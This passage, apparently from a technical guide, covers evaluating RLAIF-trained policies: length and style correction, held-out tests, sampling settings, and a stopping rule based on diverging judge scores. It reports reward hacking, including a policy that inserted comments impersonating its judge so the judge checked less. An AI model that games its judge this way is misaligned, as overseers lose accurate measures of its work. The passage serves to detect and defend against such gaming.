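Here $\Delta$ is how many more tokens the policy wrote than its opponent, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the comparisons. The win rate at equal length is $\sigma(a)$. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons and its responses are always about 100 tokens longer than the opponent's average. If $b$ is 0.003, length contributes 0.3 of the 0.41 log-odds, and the win rate at equal length is about 53%.

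Sometimes a longer answer is better because it contains more useful information, and the adjustment removes that benefit too. It's worth reporting both figures.

Adjusting for style doesn't expose every trick a policy uses to please the judge. Arena-Hard can correct scores for style, including length. Another Llama 3.1 8B policy in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* learned from an 8B judge that compared responses in pairs. On hard prompts, the correction lowered its score from 97.2% to 86.2%, still almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. For the policy that invented rules, the correction raised the creative-writing score from 85.6% to 89.6%.

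### Questions with known answers

Even a policy trained only for helpfulness or good summaries should be tested on maths, coding and factual knowledge before and after training. These tests can't show that its open-ended answers improved, but no judge can distort the results. A clear drop in scores is a reason to reject the policy or at least examine it more closely.

How much a policy appears to improve can depend on how it generates its answers. In Wang's experiments, accuracy during training rose in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and policy, which looks like real learning. But with the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on new problems rose by 23 points after 50 steps when it sampled its answers at random from its own probabilities, and by only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when it always took the most likely next token. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the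 answers it already favoured.

A developer could get much of that benefit without training, by making the SFT model's sampling less random. The test should therefore compare the SFT model and the trained policy, each at its best sampling settings.

### Stopping when the scores part

Testing only at the end of training can miss a better policy from earlier in the run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising. When the model was instead rewarded for correct answers, accuracy peaked at about 77%.

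The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its responses contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less. A developer could watch for this shortening without knowing any correct answers.

The policy hacked weaker judges faster. When a second copy of the policy criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy stayed close to its peak for longer, and the peak rose to about 75%. This only worked with a word limit on the criticism, because without one the critic learned to win by writing at length.

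Kenton and colleagues point out that without correct answers, a developer can't tell where the peak is. An independent score can give a rough idea:

1. At regular intervals, have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts.
2. Have the training judge and an unrelated judge each compare the answers with the SFT model's.
3. Stop if the training judge's win rate keeps rising over several checks while the other judge's stays level or falls.
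4. Go back to the checkpoint with the best independent score, and test it on new prompts with human evaluators.

The new prompts are necessary because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. On 200 problems, an accuracy of 61% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the highest score would look about 6 points better than it is. Checkpoints from one run share some of their errors, so the overestimate is smaller.

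This rule works only if the two scores diverge, and with the reasoning judges they never did. The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden jump in both scores is a reason to stop and read the policy's responses. Since all 100 inspected responses used the same trick, reading ten would have been enough to reject that policy.
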